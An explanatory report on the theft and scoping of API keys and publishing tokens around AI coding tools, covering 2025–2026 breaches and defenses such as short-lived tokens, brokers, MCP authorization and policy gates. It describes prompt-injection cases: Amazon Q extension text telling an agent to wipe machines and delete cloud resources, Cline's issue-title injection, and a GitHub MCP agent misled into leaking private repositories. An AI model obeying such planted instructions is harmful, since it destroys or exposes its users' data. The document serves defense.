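Every program that uses a bearer key needs a readable copy of it and sends the key with every request. By contrast, a developer who logs in to a remote machine over SSH, the standard protocol for remote login, usually keeps a private key on their laptop and uses it to sign a fresh challenge each time. The private key is never sent over the network, so the server doesn't receive it.

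Those copies end up where other software can read them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Extension Flaw Exposes Developer API Keys* (2026) reports that LayerX researchers found that Cursor kept API keys in a local database that any installed extension could open. Cursor replied that users are responsible for deciding what to trust, and it had not fixed the flaw as of 28 April 2026. According to ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets*, the security company Wiz looked at 50 AI companies in 2025 and found that 65 per cent had exposed working secrets on GitHub, many in deleted copies of repositories.

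Copying a key leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. Removing the file that leaked the key doesn't stop the thief, because the service still accepts the copy. Business Standard's *Hackers target AI supply chains as stolen tokens fuel new cyber threat* quotes the security company CloudSEK as saying that a malicious package can disappear within minutes, while the credentials it copied may work for weeks or months unless their owners replace them.

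### Four kinds of key

| Credential | What it normally allows | Can a thief use it to change software that others run? |
|---|---|---|
| Model key | Requests to a model at the owner's expense | Rarely, and only if it also covers files or models that the owner's tools use |
| Storage key | Reading stored files, and replacing them if the key permits writing | Yes, if it can write to a place that holds software; otherwise only by finding another credential in the files |
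| Repository token | Reading private code, and changing it if the token permits writing | Yes, once somebody merges the change or an automated build picks it up |
| Publishing token | Releasing a new version of a package or extension | Yes, immediately |

A thief could tamper with the date library that the online shop's agent installed by stealing either write access to its repository or its publishing token. With write access, the thief still has to get a change past the maintainers or write directly to the branch they build releases from. The publishing token lets the thief skip the repository, build a version on their own machine and upload it under the library's name. Everyone who installs the latest version then gets the thief's copy.

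Attackers know that some stolen credentials are worth more than others. Google's threat intelligence group reported in September 2026 that a criminal group it calls UNC6780 takes tokens from the memory of GitHub's build machines and uses them to publish tampered packages. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* adds that these packages pass automated trust checks, as one would expect of software published with a genuine token. The group also collects credentials for AI tools, but sells those to other criminals.

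### When a stolen model key costs more than money

People usually treat a stolen model key as a billing problem because most known thieves seem to want cheap access to models. Aikido Security found at least 15 plugins on the JetBrains marketplace that posed as AI coding assistants and had about 70,000 installations between them. The plugins worked as advertised, but they also sent a developer's API key to the attacker as soon as the developer saved it in the settings. They had a paid tier whose customers received a key for free model calls. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fifteen JetBrains Marketplace Plugins Steal API Keys* reports Aikido's guess that the attacker stole keys to supply these customers.

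Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, told Business Standard that some companies lost millions of dollars before they discovered the theft. The thieves resell the access at a steep discount through proxies known as "transfer stations", which this report calls routers. Whoever runs such a router can alter the answers its customers receive, so a theft that costs the owner only money can also put those customers at risk. Nobody has measured how many discount routers run on stolen keys.

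For the owner, there are at least four ways in which the loss can go beyond the bill.

- **Shared files.** A key like the one in Donenfeld and Vanunu's test, which opened a whole team's uploads, lets a thief plant files. If a colleague's agent later reads one, the thief has influenced its work with nothing but a model key.
- **Private models and data.** One company in Wiz's 2025 study had leaked tokens for Hugging Face, a site where companies store models. They opened about a thousand private models, according to ITPro.
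- **Administrative rights.** Unit 42 warns that developer accounts often carry permission to create keys and set up models. A thief who creates a second key keeps access after the owner revokes the first. One who can replace the model behind a company's coding tool could change every answer it gives, though none of the 2025 and 2026 incidents described below went that far.
- **Interruption.** A provider that detects abuse may block the key, and every agent or product that depends on it then stops working until the owner installs a new one.

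LayerX adds the exposure of prompts and outputs to the list. A stolen key exposes them only if the provider keeps old conversations where the key can fetch them, because the ability to send new requests doesn't reveal anyone else's. "Only a billing problem" therefore fairly describes a key that can request model output and nothing else. Teams that hold a broader key, or don't know what theirs can do, can't assume the harm is limited to billing.

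### The attacks on AI platforms in October and November 2026

Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for building and hosting AI applications that reported security incidents in October and the first days of November 2026. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that Wiz's first list, published on 30 October, had nine cases, from Fireworks AI on 6 October to Northflank on 30 October itself. Wiz then added Nvidia's Brev, Trigger.dev, Chainstack, kernel.sh and Blacksmith. A possible attack on RunPod remained unconfirmed. Wiz named the series "Black October", according to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*.

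The attackers repeatedly targeted environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. Developers sensibly use them to supply passwords and API keys without writing these into the code. But a hosting platform then has to store the keys in a form it can read, because it passes them to the customer's program at every start. Somebody who breaks into such a platform can collect keys from many companies at once, including companies that have never mishandled a key.

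Customers may not be able to tell whether an intruder took their keys. Northflank asked its customers to treat every environment variable as compromised and replace all their credentials. It later confirmed that some customers had reported unauthorised use of their AI keys. Another platform, Zeabur, announced that it would close because of its own incident.

Wiz followed two stolen keys from the first test to mass use and put the combined cost at more than 100,000 dollars at list prices. Larger claims circulated on social media, including one that 371,000 dollars in cryptocurrency had been stolen through keys stored on the platform Railway. Infobae points out that nobody has independently verified these claims.

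Wiz found no vulnerability common to the many break-ins of those five weeks and not enough evidence to attribute them all to one group, though several investigations were still open. Independent groups could produce the same pattern as a single culprit, because anyone who steals model keys can sell them in the same market. Google had warned in September that UNC6780's success and the public release of its malware would encourage imitators.

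Automation may also have contributed. Between 3 October and mid-November, Amazon's decoy servers recorded AI agents searching for exposed AI applications, extracting stored keys, testing them and keeping the ones that worked. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* says the agents preferred routers because one router can hold keys for several providers. The agents left their instructions and findings on the decoys, but Amazon could not verify every success they reported. The campaign's dates overlap with Wiz's list, but its recorded targets were applications that companies host themselves, so it doesn't explain how intruders got into the hosting platforms.

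Wiz's figure is the number of platforms that reported an incident. It doesn't measure how many keys the attackers took, and it leaves out any platform that hasn't noticed a break-in.

### The OpenCode Console breach

The OpenCode agent is a free program that developers run themselves, while OpenCode Console is a separate online service for teams. A team stores its keys for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google in Console, which attaches them to members' requests. All the keys are then in one place, and members never see them or need to keep them on their laptops.

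On the night of 16 October 2026, someone gained unauthorised access to an OpenCode system. In an email to customers, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*, the company described it as "a legacy system that we were in the process of decommissioning". Provider keys saved in customers' workspaces may have leaked. The company said the breach affected 1.4 per cent of Console users, all of whom had linked outside providers.

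The percentage is hard to convert into a number of victims. Exame's *OpenCode relata ataque de destilação em massa e alerta usuários afetados* (2026) notes that OpenCode gave no count of accounts. Its chief executive had claimed about 13 million monthly users in July, but that figure covers the agent, which can be used without Console.

The harm customers reported was financial. Developers described unauthorised charges of hundreds of dollars, and several of more than $1,000, according to UA.News' *OpenCode Console incident affected 1.4% of users*, which cites TechCrunch. Anthropic and Google blocked keys they considered compromised. OpenAI said it had worked with OpenCode to restore access and return the credit the attackers had used.

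OpenCode called the incident part of "a large scale distillation attack". Distillation means training one model on another's answers to give it some of the same abilities. OpenCode offered no evidence that anyone had trained a model this way, and experts whom TechCrunch consulted doubted the label. The description is plausible, since distillation needs a great many answers and a batch of stolen keys would spread the cost and traffic over many accounts. Resale would also produce heavy traffic on stolen keys. The content of the requests might show which explanation is right, because a reseller's customers ask for unrelated things while somebody collecting training material works through a plan. The model providers are in the best position to check this, but none of the accounts of the incident mentions a published finding from them.

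The label "distillation attack" makes no difference to a customer with a bill, but it could matter to OpenCode. The term sounds like a campaign against the large model companies, with OpenCode's customers as bystanders, whereas the customers' keys leaked from OpenCode's own old system.

There are no reports that the attackers changed any model's answers. Console acts as a router, so attackers who controlled the running service might have been able to do so, but OpenCode described only the exposure of stored keys.

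Dax Raad, a co-founder of the company behind OpenCode, said that attackers kept trying to get in for 48 hours and that the AI models his team used to analyse malicious code began refusing to do so. OpenCode then joined an OpenAI programme that gives verified defenders access to models that refuse less often.

### From a vendor's key to a tampered extension

Fireworks AI runs models for other companies, including the makers of the Cursor editor. On 29 October 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace served a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. Cursor published its full report on 13 November, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026). *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) quotes the report: "An attacker obtained an access key we had issued to Fireworks." The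 attack then went through five steps.

1. **The storage key.** The key gave read-only access to a bucket, a storage area in the cloud that Cursor used to share data with Fireworks. The attacker copied data from it.
2. **The stored sessions.** The bucket held records of coding agent sessions, mostly from 2025, by users who had not switched on Cursor's Privacy Mode. Some records contained API credentials that nobody had blacked out. TecnoAndroid gives Cursor's figures as under 0.05 per cent of users for the sessions and under 0.01 per cent of customers for the credentials.
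3. **The internal services.** Some of these credentials opened online tools that Cursor's staff used. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* lists what the attacker found there: archived repositories that were not in production, limited support data, usage figures, summaries of some conversations with agents, and credentials that customers had sent to the support team.
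4. **The publishing credential.** Cursor's monitoring noticed the intrusion, and the company revoked the Fireworks key and replaced the credentials it knew to be exposed. But by then, TecnoAndroid reports, the attacker already held one that could put extensions on the marketplace.
5. **The extension.** The attacker used it to place altered copies of the Claude Code extension in the cache from which the marketplace serves downloads. They carried the genuine extension's identifier, so editors treated them as a normal update.

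The first key was tightly restricted by the usual standards, with read-only access to a single bucket. It still led to altered software, because the bucket contained other keys and the systems those keys opened contained more. The owner of a read-only key has to know what is in the data to judge what the key can do. That is hard with session records, because the files and command output in them may contain a password that the developer never typed.

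Fireworks also held other customers' conversations. Notion, which makes a note-taking program with a built-in AI assistant, confirmed that attackers had obtained chat transcripts from less than 1 per cent of its workspaces. Most of the transcripts were not directly linked to an account, but they contained whatever users had typed, including any keys pasted into the chats, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to the Fireworks AI Hack*.

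### What the tampered extension did

The malicious copies were available for roughly 11 hours, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*. Cursor first named version 2.1.313 and later added 2.1.312 for Windows and macOS. Its figure of 5,000 users is the maximum number who requested those copies from the cache that day, not the number of infected machines.

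The added code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. It tried to set up remote access over SSH that would persist after the editor closed. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that the code also sent the attacker the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like credentials. The names were enough to show which computers were worth returning to.

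The remote login would have failed on most Windows and Mac machines, because switching on SSH there needs administrator rights that the extension normally lacked, and because the code contained errors. Machines that already accepted SSH logins did not have this protection. Removing the extension did not remove the backdoor, so affected users also had to find and delete the attacker's SSH key and startup entries.

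The attack altered a tool that developers trusted. None of the published analyses mentions altered model answers, and Anthropic's models and servers were not involved. But on a machine where the backdoor worked, the attacker might soon have been able to alter answers too, because someone who can log in as the developer can also change where an agent sends its requests.

Fireworks ran models for Cursor, so the intruders at Fireworks might also have been able to tamper with the answers Cursor's users received. The accounts describe the intruders copying data, including model weights, but none describes altered output. Cursor still moved all its model traffic away from Fireworks.

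### Which Fireworks breach exposed the key

Fireworks had two breaches in October 2026, and the public accounts do not settle which of them exposed Cursor's key.

Fireworks discovered the first breach on 6 October. Somebody had used internal credentials to read the environment variables of evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. Fireworks said at the time that it had found no sign of access to models, training data or queries. The second breach began on 23 October at an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines, and on 24 October the attackers used that breach to enter Fireworks' development systems, according to the Russian business magazine Инк. They copied billing information, model weights and datasets.

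Notification dates help show which breach affected the other victims. Cybernews' *Uber data breach exposes thousands of drivers’ licenses* reports that Fireworks notified Uber on 9 October, so Uber's loss of drivers' personal data must date from the first breach. Fireworks notified Notion on 2 November, and UA.News' *Fireworks AI cyberattack exposed Notion customer chats* links Notion's case to the break-in at the cloud company.

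The evidence on Cursor leans towards the second breach. Bloomberg reported that Fireworks was working with Notion and Cursor on the consequences of the 24 October attack, as summarised in UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*. Инк also groups Cursor with that attack. But the first intruder read environment variables, where companies typically keep storage keys. Neither Rojas nor Network Security Magazine dates the theft of the key, although both describe the rest of the chain in detail.

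Which breach leaked the key affects how both companies should be judged. If it was the first, the key may have kept working for at least two weeks after Fireworks found an intruder among its customers' secrets, and replacing it promptly could have prevented everything that followed. If it was the second, the attacker got from the bucket to the marketplace in about five days, and even a quick response might have come too late.

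Misuse of a vendor's stolen credentials may be hard to notice. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the attacker in Uber's case used valid Fireworks credentials to read data in a cloud environment Uber had built for Fireworks, and that Uber's alerts never fired.

### Open VSX and the early reports

Cursor later reported that the attacker had altered only the copies of the malicious extension in Cursor's own cache, and that nobody had compromised Open VSX, an open marketplace for extensions run by the Eclipse Foundation. The first public account had wrongly placed the extension on Open VSX. Help Net Security reported on 30 October that Phorion, the security company that found the extension, had located it there.

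Cursor gets its extensions from Open VSX and serves them to users from the cache, so someone who examined the file on a Cursor user's machine could easily have mistaken it for an Open VSX download. A malicious file on Open VSX itself would also have threatened users of other editors that rely on it, such as Windsurf. If Cursor's account is correct, only people who downloaded the extension through Cursor's marketplace were at risk. Microsoft confirmed that neither its own marketplace nor the npm package for Claude Code had carried the malicious version.

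### Amazon Q, Nx and Cline

Three earlier incidents also ended in altered software, and each began with a weakness in how a project handled contributions from strangers.

| Incident | Credential that mattered most | What the attacker altered | Model answers altered in transit? | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Repository token | The coding tool | No | None confirmed, because the code failed to run |
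| Nx, August 2025 | Publishing token | A build tool | No | Stolen credentials |
| Cline, February 2026 | Publishing token | The coding tool's installer | No | Unwanted software on developers' machines |
| OpenCode Console, October 2026 | Customers' model keys | Nothing reported | None reported | Unauthorised charges |
| Cursor, October 2026 | Publishing credential | An extension for a coding tool | None reported | Attempted backdoor |

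Amazon Q is Amazon's AI coding assistant, and its extension for the VS Code editor has a public repository. In its security bulletin, Amazon traced the attack to a GitHub token in the project's build configuration that had more permissions than it needed. According to PC Gamer's *Hacker claims to have exposed Amazon's 'AI security theater'*, the attacker told the news site 404 Media that they had submitted a pull request from a random account with no existing access and received administrator credentials "on a silver platter".

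They used this access to add text to the extension instructing an AI agent to wipe the machine it ran on and delete the owner's cloud resources. Amazon published the altered extension on 17 July 2025 as version 1.84.0. Jacobs, in *Amazon's AI coding assistant exposed nearly 1 million users*, reports that it went out to nearly a million users before the company noticed. Amazon concluded that a syntax error had stopped the code from running and that no customer had lost anything. The attacker claimed to have broken the code on purpose, as a warning. If it had worked, the model would have received a destructive request from a genuine Amazon program and might well have followed it, so checking that the answer came from the right model would not have helped.

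Nx is a widely used build tool for JavaScript projects. According to its maintainers' advisory, a GitHub workflow could run the title of a pull request as a command. An attacker used this flaw to steal the project's npm publishing token and released malicious versions of Nx and several plugins on 26 August 2025. When a developer installed one, a script searched the machine for credentials and uploaded any it found to a public repository in the victim's GitHub account.

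According to Techzine's *Wiz*, the script also called any installed command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q to help look for files worth stealing. The attacker had altered Nx, but not the AI tools or the models' answers. The tools were useful because they could already read the developer's files, so the malware could have used even a coding agent that the developer rarely ran.

Cline, an open-source coding agent, used a model to sort the bug reports that users filed on GitHub. In February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan published a way to exploit this through prompt injection. A stranger could put instructions in the title of a report, and the model could follow them and run commands in Cline's automated workflow. From there, an attacker could steal the credentials that Cline used to publish its software.

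Cline removed the workflow and began replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong one and left an exposed npm token working. On 17 February somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program, which stayed on npm for about eight hours. According to Cline's advisory, the attacker left the program itself unchanged and added only an installation step that installed OpenClaw, the open-source agent that Liu and colleagues included in their router tests. OpenClaw isn't malware, so most affected developers probably suffered little harm, but the same step could have installed malware.

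## Limiting what each credential can do

The Cline attacker needed only one working npm token to publish under Cline's name. Tighter limits on a credential reduce what a thief can do with it, although they don't prevent its theft.

Six limits together make up a credential's scope. The examples below are for the agent that fixes the online shop's delivery dates.

| Limit | What it restricts | Example |
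|---|---|---|
| Resource | Which repositories, files or accounts the credential opens | Only the shop's repository |
| Action | What the holder can do there | Read code and propose changes |
| Intended recipient | Which service should accept the credential | Only the code host |
| Lifetime | How long it works | One hour |
| Network origin | Where requests may come from | The company's own network |
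| Spending | How much the holder can run up in charges | 20 dollars a day for model requests |

A credential can limit what its holder can do without limiting who can use it. The key that Cursor issued to Fireworks, for example, could only read a single storage area, but anyone who stole it could use it.

Limiting a token to one recipient stops a token for the issue tracker from working at the code host. It doesn't stop a thief from using the stolen token at the issue tracker, because the tracker is the right recipient. Restricting the network locations from which the token can be used could prevent that, as could requiring the agent to prove it holds a private key that it never sends.

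### One agent with two possible tokens

Suppose the agent only fixes bugs in the shop's repository. The quickest way to set it up is to reuse a token that never expires and can change every repository in the organisation and publish its packages. The alternative is a token that works for one hour in one repository and lets the agent propose changes but not merge or publish them. Suppose also that, in either case, a thief copies the token ten minutes after the agent starts.

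| What the thief tries to do | Organisation-wide token | One-hour token |
|---|---|---|
| Read private code | Every repository | The shop's repository, for 50 minutes |
| Change code | Any repository | Only on a separate branch, as a proposal |
| Merge a change | Yes, unless a rule requires someone else's approval | No |
| Publish a package | Yes | No |
| Find more credentials | Any that developers left in any repository | Any that they left in the shop's repository |
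| Come back next week | Yes, until somebody revokes the token | No |

The one-hour token still leaves some risk. The thief keeps any code they copied. A malicious proposal also stays in the repository after the token expires, so a colleague could merge it later. Many projects run tests on every proposed change, so the thief's code may run on a build machine before anyone approves it. That machine shouldn't hold a credential that can publish software.

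The protection a short lifetime gives depends on how quickly a thief uses the credential. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, cites research by Wiz on TeamPCP, the group behind the Trivy attack, as showing that thieves exploited the stolen credentials within hours. A one-hour token might have expired by then, but a one-day token would still have been valid. An automated attack can use a token within seconds. Short lifetimes help most against slow thefts. For example, the LiteLLM master key that leaked in May still worked in October.

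The narrow token also gives little protection if the agent runs on a laptop where the developer is logged in to everything. An altered command could copy the developer's own login instead of using the agent's token.

### Fine-grained repository tokens

GitHub offers fine-grained tokens for this purpose. A developer creates one as follows:

1. They select the repositories that the token opens.
2. They choose no access, read access or write access for each kind of data, such as code, pull requests and build workflows.
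3. They set an expiry date.
4. If the organisation requires it, an administrator approves the token before it works on the organisation's repositories.

A token like this still belongs to the developer. For an agent that runs regularly, the organisation can instead register a GitHub App, which has its own identity. A program outside the agent's sandbox uses the app's private key to request a token for particular repositories, and GitHub issues one that expires after an hour. The organisation can then tell from the logs which changes came from the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six government agencies from five countries, also recommends giving every agent its own identity and keys.

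On GitHub, the permission to push a branch also covers merging a pull request, so a token's settings alone can't let an agent propose changes without also letting it merge them. The organisation has to protect the main branch with a rule that requires approval from another account. It should also deny the agent permission to edit build workflows, because a changed workflow could expose the build's credentials.

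### Publishing without a stored key

Build systems have traditionally kept a publishing token in their settings, where malicious code can find it. PyPI has offered an alternative called trusted publishing since 2023, and npm since 2025:

1. A maintainer tells the registry which repository and build workflow may publish the package.
2. When that workflow runs, the build service gives it a signed identity token. This token names the repository, the workflow and the registry that should accept it.
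3. The workflow sends the identity token to the registry.
4. The registry checks the signature and compares the names with the maintainer's entry.
5. If they match, the registry returns a publishing token for that package. On PyPI, it expires after 15 minutes.

The project no longer has a long-lived publishing token that an attacker could steal. With the same setup, Cline would not have had the npm token it failed to revoke, and LiteLLM's build would not have contained the PyPI token that malicious code took in March.

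It might not have stopped the LiteLLM attack, however, because malicious code that runs inside a trusted workflow can request a fresh publishing token. A project should therefore publish from a separate job that runs no scanners or tests and only uploads the finished package. This doesn't help if an attacker can start the genuine release process, as happened at LiteLLM in October.

### A broker that keeps the key away from the agent

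A credential broker is a program that holds a key and attaches it to an agent's requests, so the agent can use the key without seeing it. For the delivery-date bug, it could work like this:

1. The agent runs in a sandbox that contains no keys, and a firewall lets it connect only to the broker.
2. The agent asks the broker to open a pull request in the shop's repository.
3. The broker checks the destination, the repository and the action against a list of permitted requests.
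4. If the request is on the list, the broker attaches the key and forwards it to the code host.
5. The broker returns the code host's answer without the key.

If a broker holds the credentials outside the sandbox, an altered command that searches the sandbox for them finds none. The broker can also enforce limits that the outside service doesn't offer. For MCP servers, NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) similarly recommends a filtering proxy that permits outgoing connections only to specific addresses and with specific methods.

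The company Project Navi has proposed a stricter version for software-development agents. This design puts the untrusted agent, the broker and a runner with greater privileges in separate containers, and prompts a person for informed consent to sensitive actions. The proposal draws on the company's own platform, so it shows that such a system can be built but is weak evidence of how well the system resists attack.

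If a broker forwards every request without checking it, an attacker who controls the agent can do everything the key allows without having a copy of the key. A broker also collects many keys in one place, as OpenCode Console did. It is safer for the broker to request short-lived tokens when it needs them than to store permanent keys. If a provider offers only permanent keys, the team should delete them from any system it retires.

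### How MCP limits a token to one server

An agent may use a dozen MCP servers, each run by a different operator. If one token worked at all of them, any operator could use it at the others. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) addresses this in the specification's 28 July 2026 revision, which was current as of September according to WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software. The rules build on OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may access your account.

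1. The agent contacts the MCP server without a token. The server refuses the request and indicates where to get a token and, ideally, which permissions it needs.
2. The agent sends the developer to an authorisation server, which issues tokens, and names the MCP server it wants to use.
3. The developer approves the request, and the authorisation server issues a token.
4. The agent sends this token with every request. The MCP server must check that the token is meant for it and reject any other.
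5. If a later action needs more permission, the server should list what is missing, and the agent can ask the developer for a broader token.

An MCP server often has to call another API, such as the issue tracker's. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server from passing on the token it received from the agent and requires it to get a separate one from the tracker's authorisation server. If servers could forward tokens, the tracker's logs might show the wrong sender, and a thief could use an MCP server to get stolen tokens past the tracker's controls. Model Context Protocol (2026) also forbids agents from reusing their client credentials when a server switches to a different authorisation server.

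These rules have large gaps. Authorisation is optional in MCP, and the NSA found that many implementations omit authentication. WorkOS reports that many developers still leave out the steps that name and check the recipient, though naming it has been compulsory since June 2025. Servers on the developer's own machine normally skip the process and read their credentials from environment variables, which attackers repeatedly targeted in the autumn of 2026.

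The NSA also criticised MCP for not requiring tokens to expire or change regularly. The NSA was assessing the previous revision, but the current one still only recommends short-lived access tokens and sets no maximum lifetime. For some kinds of client, it does require refresh tokens, the longer-lived tokens used to obtain new access tokens, to be replaced when used.

Permissions can also build up during a session. Under the Model Context Protocol, an agent requesting a broader token should also request its earlier permissions so that it doesn't lose any. This avoids repeated prompts, but by the end of a long session the agent may have far more access than its current step needs. Starting each task with a new token would keep the scope small.

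### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its greater rights on the attacker's behalf. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

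Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how this can happen to an MCP server that connects many users to another company's API under one fixed identity:

1. A developer approves the server's access to their account. The other company remembers this approval in the developer's browser.
2. An attacker registers their own program with the same MCP server and gets the developer to click a link.
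3. The other company recognises the server's identity and the earlier approval, so it doesn't ask again.
4. The MCP server sends the resulting authorisation code to the attacker's program, which exchanges it for access in the developer's name.

The developer approved the server but not the attacker's program. The specification therefore requires the server to ask the developer to approve each program before the server contacts the other company. The consent page must show the program's name, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the token.

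The ban on forwarding tokens addresses a related problem, in which an API trusts a token because a familiar server delivered it. Neither rule would have stopped the GitHub MCP attack, in which a GitHub issue written by a stranger misled the agent. The right agent sent a valid token to the right server. The agent was the confused deputy, because it used the owner's access to private repositories on the stranger's behalf. According to the NSA, users of the GitHub MCP server gave its tools blanket access to their repositories.

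### Restrictions and spending caps on model keys

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offered some way to restrict model keys by 2025:

- **OpenAI:** A key could belong to a single project and have permission for only some API functions. Administrators could also set a monthly budget for each project.
- **Anthropic:** A key belonged to a workspace, and administrators could set a spending limit for the workspace.
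- **Google:** Customers could restrict a Google Cloud key to particular APIs and network addresses. A Google Cloud budget sent alerts but did not by itself stop further spending.

Providers change these controls often, so administrators should check the current documentation before relying on them. In particular, they need to know whether a "limit" blocks further requests or only sends an email, because a thief can keep using the credential until someone reads the email and acts on it.

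After the OpenCode breach, the security company Safeguard advised customers to create a separate key for each project or workspace, with spending limits and budget alerts. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Safeguard also recommended giving Console its own restricted key, so that a leak there wouldn't affect a production system.

A hard spending cap limits how much a stolen key can cost the team. But it also lets a thief stop the team's work by using up the budget, which is another reason to give production systems their own keys. A cap doesn't protect prompts or prevent altered answers.

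### Official advice on agent credentials

On 1 May, the American cybersecurity agency CISA (2026), the NSA and other agencies announced joint guidance that recommends limiting each credential to the resources, operations and time a job requires. It advises organisations to replace permanent keys with ones that expire when the job ends, and to issue credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them.

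It also warns against checking an agent's permissions only once, when it starts. If the organisation later withdraws a permission, the agent may still act on the old approval. Checking each request avoids this, and a broker can do the checking.

The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Many development teams already ignore this by letting agents change sensitive systems, such as those that handle payments. Allowing an agent only to propose changes comes closer to following the advice.

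NIST, the American standards institute, has not got as far. In its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), it asks how organisations should identify agents and issue, update and revoke their keys. NIST wants to adapt existing standards such as OAuth instead of inventing new ones, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports that the concept paper drew more than 600 responses and that NIST plans a demonstration project.

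### Which limit might have stopped four attacks

The table below applies the six limits to four earlier cases. The last two columns are inferences from the published accounts, since nobody has repeated the attacks with tighter credentials.

| Case | Limit most likely to have broken the chain (inference) | What the attacker could still have done (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | Action: a build token without write access | Proposed a malicious change and hoped that somebody would merge it |
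| OpenCode Console | Network origin: model keys that work only from Console's servers | Used the keys from inside Console, if the attacker controlled a server there |
| Cursor | Lifetime: credentials that expire before anyone finds them in old session records | Read the session records themselves |
| GitHub MCP | Resource: a token for the public repository only | Misled the agent into changing the public repository |

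The inference is strongest for GitHub MCP, because the leak depended on access to the private repositories. It is weaker for Cursor, because the accounts don't give the age of the credentials that worked. Most of the stolen sessions dated from 2025, though, so short-lived credentials in them would have expired long before October 2026.

OpenCode customers could have applied the limit only if their model provider supported it and Console sent its requests from fixed addresses. A spending cap would have been easier to set and would have reduced the unauthorised charges, but it would not have prevented them.

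### "A well-scoped agent can still write bad code"

The main objection to these limits is that an attacker may not need a broader token. The agent is supposed to change the shop's code, so a hostile router or a poisoned documentation page can make it add a vulnerability to that code without exceeding the token's scope. None of the six limits involves checking the quality of a change.

This is correct, and no credential setting can fix it. But writing bad code does much less harm if the agent cannot also approve and publish it. An organisation can divide these rights:

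- **Write:** The agent changes code on its own branch and opens a pull request.
- **Approve:** A person reviews the change and merges it from an account that the agent cannot use. If the agent changes anything after the review, the approval lapses.
- **Publish:** A separate release process builds the software from the main branch, and starts only when an authorised person confirms the release.

With this arrangement, an attacker who controls the agent still has to get the weakness past a reviewer before it reaches customers. Reviewers are far from perfect, as the experiment by Braz and colleagues showed, so they may miss it. Separating the rights also doesn't restrict the commands the agent runs on the developer's machine, so the agent still needs a sandbox.

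The rights have to be separate in practice. LiteLLM's two-engineer rule failed in October because the attacker had both engineers' tokens. Approving a release should therefore require something that a thief can't copy from a server, such as touching a physical security key. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged action. They also say that the people who design or run a system, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

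### What the limits cost

To set this up, the team has to create an identity for each agent, choose its permissions, protect the main branch and register the release workflow with the package registry. If the team runs a broker, it also has to keep the broker secure and available, because every agent stops working when the broker is down.

Narrow tokens also interrupt work. A job that updates both the date library and the shop needs access to two repositories. A long test run can outlast a one-hour token, so the program that issues tokens has to renew it. The MCP specification warns that repeated requests for more permission make a tool worse to use, and developers who see too many of them may start approving everything. An urgent repair at night may have to wait until a second person is available.

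A developer who works alone has no second person to approve a release, but they can still keep the agent's account separate from their own and confirm each release with a security key. This protects them against a stolen token, but not against a weakness they overlook.

Teams may weaken rules that get in their way, as LiteLLM did just before the October attack, so it makes sense to put the strictest limits where mistakes are hardest to undo. For most teams, that means publishing needs the strictest limits, followed by merging. The agent can still read and propose changes to the repository it works on fairly easily, provided the repository contains no passwords.

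## Checking actions before they run and proving where they came from

A narrow credential limits what an altered tool call can reach, but the agent still executes the call. A team can add a check before execution that tests whether the call looks harmful or whether the model produced it.

These checks can produce opposite results. If a router changes `example-dates` to `example-date`, as in the earlier example, a check for harmful actions may allow the installation, while a check of its origin would stop it. If the model reads malicious text in a bug report and returns a call that uploads a file of credentials, the call passes the origin check because the model did produce it, and only a check for harm can stop it.

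Teams can already install tools that check tool calls for harm before they run, but verifying where a call came from is still mostly a research proposal because it requires help from the model provider or whoever runs the router.

### Allowlists and gates that block by default

An allowlist specifies what an agent may use, such as the domains it may download from and the packages it may install. In the SIDEL experiments by Fu and colleagues, a program extracts the domains and package names from a shell command and lets the command run only if all of them are on the list. The check needs no model and takes almost no time.

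A policy gate that blocks by default also blocks any command it cannot interpret. In Claude Code, a team can build one as a hook that runs before each tool call. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* warns that the hook must return an explicit denial to block a call. If the hook crashes or takes too long, the call continues through the normal permission process, and in high-autonomy mode it simply runs. A mistyped path in the settings file disables the gate without warning. It is worth testing the gate at the start of a session with a harmless command that it should block.

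Liu and colleagues tested a gate that blocked downloads from unlisted domains and installations of unlisted packages. It stopped all 500 altered commands and all 500 altered package names. It also blocked 1 per cent of 1,000 harmless commands, all of them downloads from mirror sites missing from the list.

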